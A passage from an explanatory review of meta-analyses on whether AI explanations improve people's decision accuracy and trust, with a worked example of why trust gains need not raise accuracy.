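The differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. Compared with AI alone, the average gain was 0.11 for explanations based on features, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Cau and Spano had found that people were more accurate with counterfactuals when deciding on loans. The meta-analysis does not rule out such a benefit, because the confidence interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21.

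A few unusual results account for most of the heterogeneity in the comparison with AI alone. When Haag removed five of the 68 estimates, I² fell from 50% to 15% and the average hardly changed. Most of these experiments therefore found that explanations add little. Haag suggests that an explanation helps when its form suits the task. This resembles Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only if they let people verify an answer, but neither meta-analysis sorted the experiments by how easily people could check the AI's answers.

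Designers cannot assume that explanations will bring the small average gain in every product. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so an explanation could do considerable harm or good. That range comes from only 11 comparisons and would probably be narrower with Haag's data.

### Why trust and performance give different verdicts

On the same scale, explanations are associated with a difference of about 0.40 standard deviations in trust but only 0.09 in performance. These results are compatible because, as in the earlier worked example, accepting more of an AI's answers helps people only if enough of those answers are right.

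Suppose an explanation makes people trust an AI more, and they accept 10 percentage points more of its answers to two-choice questions, whether those answers are right or wrong. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy does not change. It rises by 3 points if the AI is right 65% of the time and by 6 points if it is right 80% of the time. A meta-analysis of trust would find the same increase in all three cases, while the average effect on performance would depend on the accuracy of the AIs the researchers had chosen. Haag could not test how much the AI's accuracy mattered, partly because many studies did not report the necessary figures.

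The common scale can also make gains in performance look smaller than they are. If someone has a 70% chance of getting each question right, her score on 20 questions will vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A real improvement of 3 points would count as at most 0.3 standard deviations. With 100 questions, luck would matter less, and the same improvement could count as up to 0.65. Trust questionnaires also have random errors, but of a different size, so a difference of 0.40 in trust is not necessarily four times as important as one of 0.09 in accuracy.

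Trust and behaviour can also change separately. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, an early kind of AI. The information made people's confidence in the system better calibrated but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Gaube and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in one of the studies of clinicians. They showed chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians and 106 radiologists, with or without marks that explained the advice. The marks had little or no effect on trust, but the non-radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with them. This explanation would look like a failure in a meta-analysis of trust, which does not measure accuracy.

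The averages also come from different sets of studies. Atf and Lewis's 90 studies cover many topics, while Haag's 33 all used tasks with answers that researchers could mark as right or wrong. Haag could not include users' trust in the analysis, so it remains unknown whether the explanations that raised trust the most also improved decisions. Researchers could find out by pooling experiments that report, for the same people, their trust, how often they accepted right answers, and how often they accepted wrong ones.
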